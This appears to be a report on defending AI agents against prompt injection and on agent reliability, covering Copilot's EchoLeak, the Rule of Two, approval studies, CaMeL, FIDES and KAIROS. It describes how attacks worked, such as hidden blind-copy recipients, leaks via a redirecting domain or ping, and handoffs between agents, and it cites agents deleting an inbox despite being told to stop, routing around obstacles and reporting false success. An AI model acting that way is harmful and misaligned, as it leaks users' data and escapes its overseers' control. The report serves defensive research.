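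According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished patching it in May. The flaw became public in June as CVE-2025-32711. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that anyone exploited it.

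Willison (2025) immediately recognised the lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. The private data and the untrusted email are obvious, but the attack didn't need a tool for sending anything. The data left when the browser displayed Copilot's answer. A designer who reviewed only Copilot's tools would have missed this route. The list of permitted domains failed to block it because one of those domains would forward requests to any other domain.

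Willison notes that vendors usually fix such attacks by blocking the path that lets data out. Ravia sees the central flaw earlier in the attack, where an email from outside the company can direct the model to internal data. This makes Copilot a confused deputy. Under the privilege-drop rule, Copilot could not have used internal documents in the same context window as the email. But people buy Copilot partly to combine a client's emails with their own files.

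### Meta's Rule of Two, and harm without theft

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta. Until software can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three needs supervision by a person or another reliable check. The addition of "change things" is important because an agent can do harm without sending data anywhere.

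Meta works through the options for a mail assistant much like Dana's:

- It reads mail only from trusted senders. Dana then has to deal with new customers herself, and an attacker who takes over a trusted sender's account still gets through.
- It has no access to sensitive data, for instance because it runs in a test environment. This is safe but of no use to Dana.
- It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. This keeps most of its usefulness.

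To compare the rules, suppose the company adds a tool for deleting mail and files. Under the trifecta, the company blocks all outside communication, and under the Rule of Two, it keeps every tool but has Dana approve each email and deletion. The table shows which of five kinds of harm each arrangement prevents.

| Harm | Privileges drop | No lethal trifecta | Rule of Two with approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
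| A stranger's email gets the price list sent out | yes, unless the list is already in the context window | yes | if Dana notices |
| A stranger's email gets Dana's mail deleted | yes | no | if Dana notices |
| A stranger's email leads to a false summary | no | no | no |
| A colleague's email gets a folder deleted that the colleague may delete | no | no | if Dana notices |
| The assistant misunderstands Dana and deletes too much | only if it has read a stranger's message first | no | if Dana notices |

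Deletion is a realistic risk. *VPI-Bench* (2025), a set of simulated attacks on agents that operate a computer, includes attempts to delete files, chat messages and emails, listed separately from attempts to leak data. Agents can also delete data without an attacker. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) opens with a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

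Meta states that the Rule of Two doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or misinformation in its answers. The original diagram was less careful and labelled every pair of properties "Safe", according to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). An agent that reads web pages and posts to a company's public account may hold no private data, but an injection could make it post something defamatory. Whether the rule forbids this design depends on whether the developer considers the account a sensitive system.

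Meta treats a fresh context window as a new session, but ChatGPT's memory feature carried an attacker's instructions from one conversation to the next. A new session therefore helps only if the software loads nothing that earlier sessions saved from untrusted sources. Meta also allows a one-way switch within a session, in which an agent first browses the web, then loses outside communication and gains access to internal systems. Text from the web is still in the context window after the switch, so the agent should also lose permission to change or delete internal data.

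### Approval as a component that fails

"If Dana notices" appears four times in the table, so it matters how often people notice. Suppose an attack leads the model to request a harmful action with probability $a$, and the person approves such requests with probability $m$. If these events are independent, the attack succeeds with probability $a \cdot m$. An approver who lets through half of the harmful requests therefore halves the attack's chance of success.

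Anthropic first reported that developers who use Claude Code accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most requests are harmless, and a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% were bad, so this figure doesn't measure how often users miss bad requests. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they evidently read some of what it asks them.

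Anthropic directly measured how often people fail to refuse dangerous commands in an experiment with paid testers, only 13.6% of whom refused one. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The figures call for some caution, because Anthropic published them to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check and the testers weren't risking their own projects. These caveats less easily explain the decline within sessions, which is what one would expect from habituation.

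Many requests never reach a person. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three read the prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them, 80 because the user had switched on automatic approval and 31 because the prompt was uninformative, with some overlap. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

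An approval prompt can also mislead the user. In an example from *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent, which has been compromised, adds a blind copy to the attacker. If the agent writes the approval text, it can leave out the extra recipient, so the user can't object to that recipient. Software should therefore build the text from the actual tool call. When 15 language models acted as approvers, all of them accepted the agent's description and all refused the version built from the call. That doesn't establish how people would respond.

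Even an accurate description of one action may not be enough to judge whether to allow it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. An injection leads the agent to copy the individual invoice lines into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name all look right.

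They gave 80 volunteers one of four approval screens and 12 requests each, half of them unsafe.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Tool call, user's original restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

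More information appears to help, but participants took about twice as long with the last screen as with the first and found it more demanding. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. When an unsafe request depended on a link across several earlier steps, both screens failed in 7 of 30 cases.

These rates are probably too favourable for everyday use. Half the requests were unsafe, which gave people reason to be suspicious, but someone reviewing real requests may see hundreds of harmless ones before an unsafe one. This may partly explain why Anthropic's testers did so much worse. An attacker may also be able to trigger several requests. At a 55% approval rate, the chance that a person approves at least one of two independent requests is about 80%.

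People are even less likely to spot a problem when nothing alerts them to it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people work with compromised agents, including a mail assistant that leaked information in a reply and then deleted the evidence. Only 8.6% noticed anything odd with just a general warning at the start, compared with 25% when alerts interrupted them at suspicious output. Participants with technical expertise did no better than the others.

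Dana could instead set rules in advance, but Yan's study suggests that this may not help. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day in which seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these excess actions. The share was about 20 percentage points lower among those who first wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then allowed two thirds of the excess actions they were asked to approve.

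Not all of those approvals were mistakes. Some people may have been glad to have the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Of the people who decided on every action, 88% allowed that call, but 35% also let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to touch.

### The price in usefulness

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems for setting an agent's permissions. They checked each one for low user effort, precisely defined policies, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model. None fully achieved all three. The five commercial agents they tried tended to either interrupt the user constantly or leave decisions to a model whose reasons the user couldn't see.

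Approving a model's actions takes much more time in some jobs than in others. At 33 seconds each, checking 20 outgoing emails takes Dana 11 minutes a day, about as long as writing one careful reply. A programmer who had to check 300 commands would spend almost three hours. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, auto mode users complete about 25% more code changes. Teams that adopt it may differ in other ways, but it is plausible that auto mode saves them time. Approval therefore makes most sense for actions that are rare and hard to undo, while narrow permissions have to limit the harm from other actions.

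To answer the supplier's question, the assistant needs to read that supplier's messages and the delivery schedule, then send one plain-text reply to the address on file. It doesn't need to read the price list, write to anyone else or delete anything. An injection could still expose the schedule or put a false promise into the reply, which is a reason for Dana to read the draft. If the supplier also asks about prices, the assistant can't answer until Dana gives it access to the price list, so she has to decide whether answering is worth the risk of putting that list in the same context window as a stranger's message.

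## Enforcing rules outside the model

Narrow permissions protect Dana only if something other than the model enforces them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues more generally that designers should assume nothing about the model's behaviour and check each action at the point where it would leave the agent and affect something else, which is how a kernel treats user programs.

Attackers kept breaking the learned defences built for image classifiers, and they have kept breaking those built for language models without much extra effort. But a model in an agent can act only through ordinary software, which can block its actions. For this to work, someone with authority must set the policy, the text that the agent reads must not be able to make it more permissive, and every action must pass through the reference monitor, even if it takes an indirect route. The trusted computing base then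 contains the host operating system, the isolation mechanism, the policy and the monitor, but not the model. Those parts must also withstand attacks by a hijacked model.

Someone can support enforcing rules outside the model without believing that models are malicious or that training them to resist attacks is wasted effort. This enforcement doesn't address false answers or guarantee that the policy is right.

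As evidence, the paper classifies eleven attacks on real products, including SpAIware, by the security principles they broke. In all eleven, information went somewhere it should not have. The paper does not report rebuilding any of the products with the proposed mechanisms and attacking them again, so the expectation that these mechanisms would stop a large fraction of attacks is a plausible judgement rather than an experimental result.

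### What a sandbox can and cannot stop

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) divides the task into confinement and authorisation. Confinement means that the agent's effects can get out only through the monitor. Authorisation means deciding which effects to allow.

A sandbox confines an agent along with any code it runs. For example, the agent might run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The agent can access only one folder of the real computer, and it reaches the network through a proxy, which forwards requests to listed addresses and drops the rest. Scripts that the agent writes then face the same limits as its tool calls. Software that checks only tool calls would check the request to run a script, but not what the script does. In the system that Hempel and colleagues built, mediation added about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2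 per network request, which is negligible next to the time a model takes to answer.

But a sandbox, like a kernel, can't prevent misuse of what it allows, such as mailing the price list to a stranger. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend sandboxing for every agent wherever possible, but they treat it as basic good practice and keep it separate from their designs against prompt injection.

### Deciding before reading

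Those designs all require that once a model has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any harmful action. They differ in how much useful work the agent can still do.

The most restrictive design is a fixed menu. A customer-service model, for example, can choose only among a link to the customer's last order, the password settings and the payment settings. The result goes to the customer and never back to the model, so nothing in an order record can influence what the model does next. A customer who tricks the model can only get a different item from the same menu. Dana's assistant can't work like this, because it has to read the supplier's question to answer it.

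A more flexible agent can read data, but only after it has fixed its actions. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the model first writes a plan with two calls, one that reads the calendar and one that sends an email to the boss's address. The software fetches the calendar only after the model has written the plan. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a third call or change the recipient, but it can change what the email says.

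When a task involves many documents, the software can give each one to a separate model that has no tools and accept only a short answer. For example, to collect this month's invoices, it can ask each model whether its file is an invoice and accept only yes or no. At most, a malicious file can cause the model to count it as an invoice, which its author could also have achieved by sending a real one.

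*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two models. The privileged model reads the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Its answer is stored in a variable, which the privileged model can refer to by name, as in "send `$summary` to Dana", without receiving the contents. Ordinary software inserts the contents when it makes the tool call.

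Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out that the division protects the choice of actions but not the data those actions use. Willison (2025) readily agreed in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. An attacker who can edit the notes replaces Bob's address with their own. The privileged model's plan then runs exactly as written and sends the document to the attacker.

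None of this helps when the malicious text is in the user's own request. Suppose a customer asks for a quote on a car and tries to talk the model into a discount. The software can have the model turn the request into a database query, then remove the request, including the customer's arguments, from the context window before the model writes the quote from the query's results.

### CaMeL on one request

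The DeepMind group, Debenedetti and colleagues, built CaMeL to close that gap. Suppose Bob works for the supplier and Dana types: "Send Bob the document he asked for in his last email." The privileged model sees only this sentence and a description of the tools. It writes a plan in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

```python
email = get_last_email(sender="Bob")
name = query_quarantined_llm(
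    "Which document does the writer ask for?", email,
    output_schema=str)
document = find_document(name)
address = get_contact("Bob")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

A custom interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan line by line. It labels each value with where the value came from and who may read it, and any value computed from others takes on their labels. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities.

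| Value | Origin | Who may read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `email` | Bob's message, untrusted | Dana and Bob |
| `name` | the quarantined model's reading of `email`, so untrusted | Dana and Bob |
| `document` | company files, but selected by an untrusted name | the people listed for that file |
| `address` | the company's address book, trusted | company staff |

The interpreter checks these labels against a policy before it runs `send_email`. The policy might require that the recipient's address come from a trusted source and that the recipient be allowed to read the attachment.

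Now suppose an attacker has taken over Bob's mailbox and writes to Dana from it, asking the assistant to forward her last fifty emails to an outside address. However the message is worded, the assistant won't forward them, because the plan has no step that forwards mail and the model that writes plans never reads the message. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that untrusted data may select between branches already in the plan but cannot add new ones.

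The attacker can instead get the quarantined model to return "price list" as the name of the document. The plan is unchanged and the address is Bob's real one, so only the policy can stop the email. If only staff may read the price list, the rule about readers blocks the email, but if the company wrote only the rule about recipients, the price list goes to the attacker.

The attacker could also ask for last year's contract, which Bob is allowed to read, and both rules would allow the request. A stricter rule could require the document name to come from a trusted source, but it would also block Bob's honest request, since the name appears only in his email. The interpreter would then have to ask Dana to approve the request, with the problems that approval brings.

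CaMeL treats the user's own request as fully trusted. If Dana pastes a paragraph from a website into her instruction, the privileged model treats it as part of her request. Willison points out that the design also has a privacy advantage. The provider of the privileged model never sees the contents of Dana's mail, and the quarantined model's job is simple enough that a small model on her own computer might do it.

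### What CaMeL costs

AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated applications and 629 cases that combine a task with an injection. Hempel and colleagues ran CaMeL on all of them with three models, using one fixed attack style and one run per case.

| Model | Attacks that succeed, no defence | With CaMeL | Tasks done without attack, no defence | With CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 0.2% | 82.7% | 38.0% |
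| Qwen3.6-35B | 28.3% | 0.4% | 87.0% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 0.0% | 29.8% | 26.5% |

A rate of 0.2% is one case out of 629. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL on the same cases. No attacks succeeded, but the adapted version completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks.

These completion rates are much lower than the 67% that *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives as CaMeL's published result. Differences in models and policies probably account for much of the gap. The runs by Hempel and colleagues also had no user to approve blocked actions, so every action that CaMeL would have referred to Dana counted as refused. The 38% is therefore a low estimate for an assistant whose owner is available to approve actions.

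Much of the loss comes from the rules rather than the difficulty of writing plans. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 attempts at banking tasks with its rules turned on, because they made many of the tasks impossible. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the account number has to come from the file, so a rule against untrusted account numbers blocks the payment.

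CaMeL also has trouble with tasks whose steps become clear only as the agent works. It writes its program before it has seen any data, so it can't handle a request such as "do whatever is on today's to-do list" unless the program anticipates every item. Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of their tests on open-ended tasks for this reason.

CaMeL also uses more computation. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task. The increase is far larger when an agent operates a computer through its screen. On 17 such tasks in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), output rose from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000, because the plan has to cover every screen that might appear. The defended agent had up to five attempts per task, which may explain part of the rise. All 17 tasks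 together cost $5.40, so price would rarely determine whether to use CaMeL.

CaMeL's guarantee also does not hold when one agent calls another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no policies on its tool calls. One agent reads a database, one sends messages, and an orchestrator instructs them both. They asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, a workplace chat service. A record in the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

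The database agent and the orchestrator handled this text as untrusted. The orchestrator then pasted the summary into its instruction to the messaging agent, which treated the whole instruction as its user's request and included the email to the attacker in its plan. This attack, designed to exploit the handoff between agents, succeeded even though CaMeL protected each agent separately. The remedy is to pass instructions and data between agents separately, with the labels attached. On an extended version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded against agents without CaMeL, 0.2% against separately protected agents, and none once the remedy was added.

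### Information-flow control in FIDES

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, in which software labels data by origin and secrecy, carries the labels along as the data is used, and blocks flows that the policy forbids. Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), applies the same idea to an ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses each step after seeing the results of the last. It gives each piece of data an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, the set of people who may read it.

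As under the trust rule for model output, one untrusted ingredient makes the result untrusted. Confidentiality works similarly: the people who may read the result are those who may read every ingredient. If $R(x)$ is the set of readers of $x$, an output $y$ computed from the texts in $C$ has the readers

$$R(y) = \bigcap_{x \in C} R(x)$$

Suppose Dana and the sales team may read the price list, and Dana and the supplier may read the supplier's message. Then only Dana may read text computed from both.

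Model output carries no record of its sources, so the software has to give it the combined labels of everything in the context window. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this the union of the input labels. It leads to label explosion, where after a few documents from different sources, all output is untrusted and hardly anyone may read it.

Costa and colleagues measured how this affects agents' ability to complete tasks. Their policy allows a consequential tool call, such as a bank transfer, only if no untrusted data could have influenced the decision to make it. It also lets an agent send information out only if every recipient is permitted to read it. Calls to some tools need to meet just one of these conditions. The table gives the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents running on GPT-4o completed when nobody attacked them.

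| Tasks | Basic agent, no policy | Basic agent with policy | FIDES with policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Once the basic agent reads an untrusted message, it loses most of its powers for the rest of the task. FIDES delays this by hiding data. If a tool's result would make the context window less trusted, the software stores the untrusted parts in variables and shows the model only the variables' names. The model can still see the trusted parts, such as the date and amount of a payment, and can ask a quarantined model to summarise hidden text and store the summary in another variable.

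Some decisions depend on the hidden text. If Dana asks the assistant to create a calendar event when one of her latest emails requests a meeting, the model has to find out whether one does. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no, and it records this restriction in the answer's label. The policy may then let the model act on the answer, even though it came from untrusted text, because a yes or no cannot contain an instruction. An attacker can still cause an unwanted calendar event by getting the quarantined model to answer yes.

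Endorsement means accepting selected untrusted data for a defined purpose. Declassification is the equivalent for secrets and permits a specified release, as when Dana decides that the supplier may see a delivery schedule marked for staff only. Both are necessary, and both again raise the question of who may grant the exception. A digital signature can prove who wrote documentation, but not that it is safe to follow.

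In the AgentDojo tests, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent without a policy and none with one. FIDES, which hides data, let through 21 attacks without a policy and none with one. The policy therefore stops the attacks, while hiding data recovers some of the usefulness the policy removes.

The zeros need qualification. Under AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks succeeded against FIDES with a policy, but Costa and colleagues rejected these successes after inspecting them. They also marked as untrusted exactly the fields where the benchmark places its attacks, whereas a company has to work out for itself which fields an attacker could write to. They left the restricted answers out of these tests, so the results don't show how well that feature works.

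FIDES also tracks only data that moves directly. If an agent books a taxi only when a confidential email mentions a merger, anyone who sees the booking learns something about the email. Tallam and Miller give a starker example for CaMeL, in which a loop sends as many harmless requests as a secret number specifies, and anyone with access to the server's log can learn the number by counting them. Preventing such leaks completely would mean forbidding nearly every visible action after the agent has read a secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

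### Rules written at the wrong level

A policy can only use what the checking software can see. In the attack that sent secret keys out of Claude Code through `ping`, the rule covered program names, but the keys leaked through the domain lookup that `ping` made. A rule limiting which domains the machine may look up would have stopped the leak, whichever program made the request.

The flaw in Cursor, CVE-2026-22708, came from the same mismatch. GCVE's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026) explains that versions before 2.3 let the agent run some shell built-ins without asking the user, even though they were not on the list of permitted commands. A built-in is a command that the shell runs itself, without starting another program. An injection could use a built-in to change environment variables, the settings that permitted commands read when they start.

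Even a small mismatch between the field names a check looks for and those a tool uses can leave some inputs unchecked. The defence tested in *The Same Zero* (2026) checked recipients in fields called `recipient`, `to`, `account`, `target` and `email`. AgentDojo's mail tool names its fields `recipients`, `cc` and `bcc`, so the check didn't cover them.

Rules at too low a level fail differently, because the software enforcing them can detect every action but not its purpose. Hempel and colleagues describe a coding agent that follows an online guide to set up a project. The guide includes a step to install a hook, a script that runs automatically whenever someone saves a version of the code. Many legitimate guides include the same step. At the file level, the agent is writing one small script, and nothing about that action shows whether the hook is malicious.

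The KAIROS system postpones the decision. It keeps the new file in a copy of the folder that only the agent can see, and lets the agent carry on. When the agent saves its code, the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to a stranger. The policy blocks that request, and KAIROS then discards the hook. KAIROS can't postpone every decision, though. If the agent needs a web page to continue, the system has to decide before fetching it.

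A fixed policy settles most cases in KAIROS, and a language model with limited authority decides the rest. On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, 2.7% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks. When the system refused everything the policy couldn't settle, completion fell to 42.7% and attack success hardly changed. These tests used simulated tools through an adapter, not the virtual machine itself. An attacker who rewrote each injection over six rounds had a success rate of 8.8%. Most of the remaining successes seem to have occurred because the user had told the agent to do what a document said, and the model that makes the final decision treated the attacker's text in the document as authorised.

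### From a wish to a policy

If Dana says "follow the instructions in this file", not even a person could say exactly what she has authorised. Most requests are less extreme, but they still have to become precise rules before ordinary software can enforce them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that these rules should allow exactly the actions that the user's words allow, in every situation the agent can reach. The paper explains that nobody can check this directly, because words such as "sensitive" have no fixed meaning and a procedure for comparing an ambiguous sentence with a formal rule will itself make mistakes.

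Suppose Dana asks the assistant to keep the supplier informed about an order. A policy could allow plain-text emails to the supplier's address on file, using data from that order. If the order is late because another customer got priority, the order record may include that reason. Dana would probably want the assistant to report the delay but not the reason, and neither her request nor the labels distinguish between the two.

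Progent, which several of these studies use for comparison, has a language model write the policy from the user's request and ordinary software enforce it. Hempel and colleagues tested it with GPT-4.1 and found that 11.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 78.2% of ordinary tasks, about twice as many as with CaMeL. But in a published test on open-ended tasks under attack, agents with Progent completed only 5.8%. A policy written at the start can't list actions that turn out to be necessary only later. And if the model leaves a loophole in the policy, the software won't block actions that exploit it.

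People can avoid some of this for repeated work. An engineer can write the policy for answering suppliers once and have colleagues review it, so Dana's wording on a given day doesn't affect it. For new kinds of request, Christodorescu and colleagues suggest policy languages simple enough for software to calculate how each added rule changes the agent's total permissions. That would reveal a rule that grants too much permission, but not one based on a misunderstanding of the user's request.

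### The objection from robust models

These measures take engineering time and prevent some tasks from being completed, while developers keep making models more resistant to attack. If an attack on a leading model now succeeds once in several hundred attempts, a company could reasonably question accepting an assistant that refuses half of its work.

The low rates are real, but they cover only the attacks that someone has tried. Even without an adaptive attacker, MetaSecAlign's failure rate rose from 1.9% on AgentDojo to 9.0% on the open-ended tasks of *AgentDyn* (2026). *AgentDyn* also supports the objection, because MetaSecAlign completed more tasks there than any other defended agent. CaMeL's protection against added steps instead depends on what the privileged model can read, so a cleverer email doesn't weaken it, although a careless policy or a bug in the interpreter would.

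Even a model that never obeyed a stranger would have to guess what its user had authorised, as in the case of the "old branches". A written rule doesn't remove that ambiguity, but someone can read the rule before the model acts. A tightened rule also still blocks everything the old one did, provided the enforcement works and stays the same, whereas a retrained model may allow something it used to refuse.

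Robust models are still useful behind these rules, because an injection can make a quarantined model give Dana a false summary, and no policy on tool calls prevents that. More capable models also make the rules less of a burden. FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, compared with 41% with GPT-4o, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the burden of their protocol for several agents tended to shrink as models improved.

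The objection is strongest for assistants whose worst mistake is minor and easy to undo. If an assistant can give away the company's price list in one email, a low failure rate is a poor substitute for a rule that the list can't leave the company, and that rule is simple enough to write.

### What companies use in late 2026

Commercial products include the simpler measures. Codex CLI runs commands in a sandbox, and Cursor has a list of permitted commands. Claude Code combines a model's assessment of each action with permission rules and an OS-enforced sandbox, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*. Christodorescu and colleagues describe approval prompts, limited permissions and activity logs as common, and Hempel and colleagues note that developers increasingly run agents in sandboxes and virtual machines.

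There is much less evidence of full information-flow control in commercial products. Researchers have released code for CaMeL and FIDES, and other groups have tested CaMeL, but only on benchmarks. None of these studies names a commercial agent built on either system. This is weak evidence that no such agent exists, because vendors don't publish everything about how their products work. Even when a commercial product includes enforcement outside the model, customers may have to switch it on. The sandbox in Claude Code, for example, is optional, and a developer who leaves it off depends on the permission rules and a model's assessment.

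## Failures that need no attacker

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes enforcing rules outside the model. These rules should block a forbidden action whether it comes from an attack, a mistake by the model or a misaligned objective (one the developers did not intend). But no policy anticipates every harmful action, and the right precautions against the actions it misses depend on how the failure happens.

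### Three kinds of fault

Dana's assistant can go wrong without an attacker. It might occasionally copy a delivery date wrongly. It might read 03/04 as 4 March in every email from a British supplier who means 3 April. If the mail server rejects an attachment as too large, the assistant might upload the file to a public website and send the supplier a link.

The miscopied date is a random error. A designer may assume that such errors happen at some steady rate and that a second try will probably come out right. The misread format is a systematic error, which recurs on similar inputs. A second try or a second copy of the model gives the same wrong date, but once someone finds the error, a few lines of ordinary code can catch it. The upload is goal-directed action, in which the agent meets an obstacle and takes an unapproved route around it. The term describes a pattern of actions, without implying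 that the model wants anything. A designer can't rely on each barrier failing only rarely, because an agent that fails at one may try the next.

One test can reveal both random and systematic errors. When Spracklen and colleagues tried to reproduce invented package names, many reappeared in every run and many others never reappeared.

Engineers who build distributed systems, in which many computers cooperate over a network, classify faults by how badly a component may behave:

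| Fault class | What the component does | Example with an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crash | stops | the model service goes down halfway through a task |
| Omission | fails to send or receive something | the agent skips a required step |
| Timing | responds too late | the agent retries until the deadline has passed |
| Byzantine | anything at all | the agent reports success on a task it did not do |

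Byzantine faults are named after a 1982 thought experiment in which generals, some of them traitors, must agree on a plan by messenger. A model's wrong answers are Byzantine faults even when they are accidental, because the model keeps running and its output looks normal. Software can detect a crash when no reply arrives, but this check misses a plausible wrong date that arrives on time and in the right format.

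With ordinary unsigned messages, Byzantine fault tolerance takes at least $3f+1$ components to withstand $f$ faulty ones, so four to withstand one. The guarantee holds only if no more than $f$ components are faulty at once. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail on the same cases. If each agent misses 5% of errors, two that fail independently would both miss 0.25% of errors, but two running on the same model might both miss nearly 5%. This limits how much voting across runs of the same model can help.

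### Errors over a hundred steps

Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$ and any error ruins the task, it completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. At 99% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. To complete 99% of such tasks, the agent needs $p = 0.99^{1/100}$, or about 99.99%, which allows about one error in 10,000 steps.

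Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest task an agent completes with a chosen success rate $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

The task length $H$ at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time is 69 steps if its accuracy per step is 99%, and 693 steps if it is 99.9%. Raising accuracy by less than one percentage point therefore lets the agent handle tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

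The formula assumes that each step has the same chance of success regardless of earlier steps, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Real agents often correct mistakes, for instance when a coding agent fixes its program after a failed test, so the formula can be too pessimistic. It can also be too optimistic, because one error can make the next more likely.

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary in which each word stood for a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had lost the correct total in more than half of its runs. If accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, 86% of runs would still have had the correct total after 15 turns.

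The team then rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Accuracy also fell somewhat with a perfect history, so the length of the context partly caused the decline. Earlier errors affected larger models too, but not models that reason before answering. GPT-5 with reasoning carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

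Some long tasks are affected less than others. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used the same family of models and found that a written counter, which the model increased by one at each step, stayed reliable where the running total had failed. An engineer can avoid the problem for totals and counters by having ordinary software keep them.

It is harder to establish whether agents get more or less reliable during realistic tasks. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed a constant hazard, a fixed risk of failure for each minute a person would need for the task. Under this model, an agent that completes 50% of eight-hour tasks would complete 80% of tasks lasting about two and a half hours and 99% of tasks lasting about seven minutes.

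Later analyses found that success rates fall more slowly with task length than they would if the risk of failure per minute were constant, and in 2026 Ord concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, would produce the same curve. Suppose half of all tasks carry a risk of 10% per minute and the rest 1%. The average risk starts at 5.5%, but after an hour it has fallen to about 1% because nearly all the surviving attempts are on easy tasks, although no task has become safer. Running the same tasks repeatedly would help separate the two explanations.

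In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each task five times to measure agents' consistency. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, one of general assistance and one of customer service. If an agent succeeds in a share $\hat p_t$ of its runs on task $t$, its outcome consistency on that task is $(2\hat p_t - 1)^2$. This is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time.

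Suppose one agent always completes the same 80 of 100 tasks, while another completes each of the 100 tasks in four runs out of five. Both have an accuracy of 80%, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second 0.36. A company can give people the 20 tasks the first agent fails, but it can't do that with the second, because any task may fail on any run.

All 15 models had low outcome consistency, and the overall reliability score rose only slightly over two years of releases. Most models coped well when the researchers made tools return errors, but many did worse when the wording of a request changed. Models' stated confidence came closer to their average success rate, but on the general benchmark it became no better at distinguishing successes from failures. An agent's stated confidence is therefore a poor basis for deciding which of its actions someone should check.

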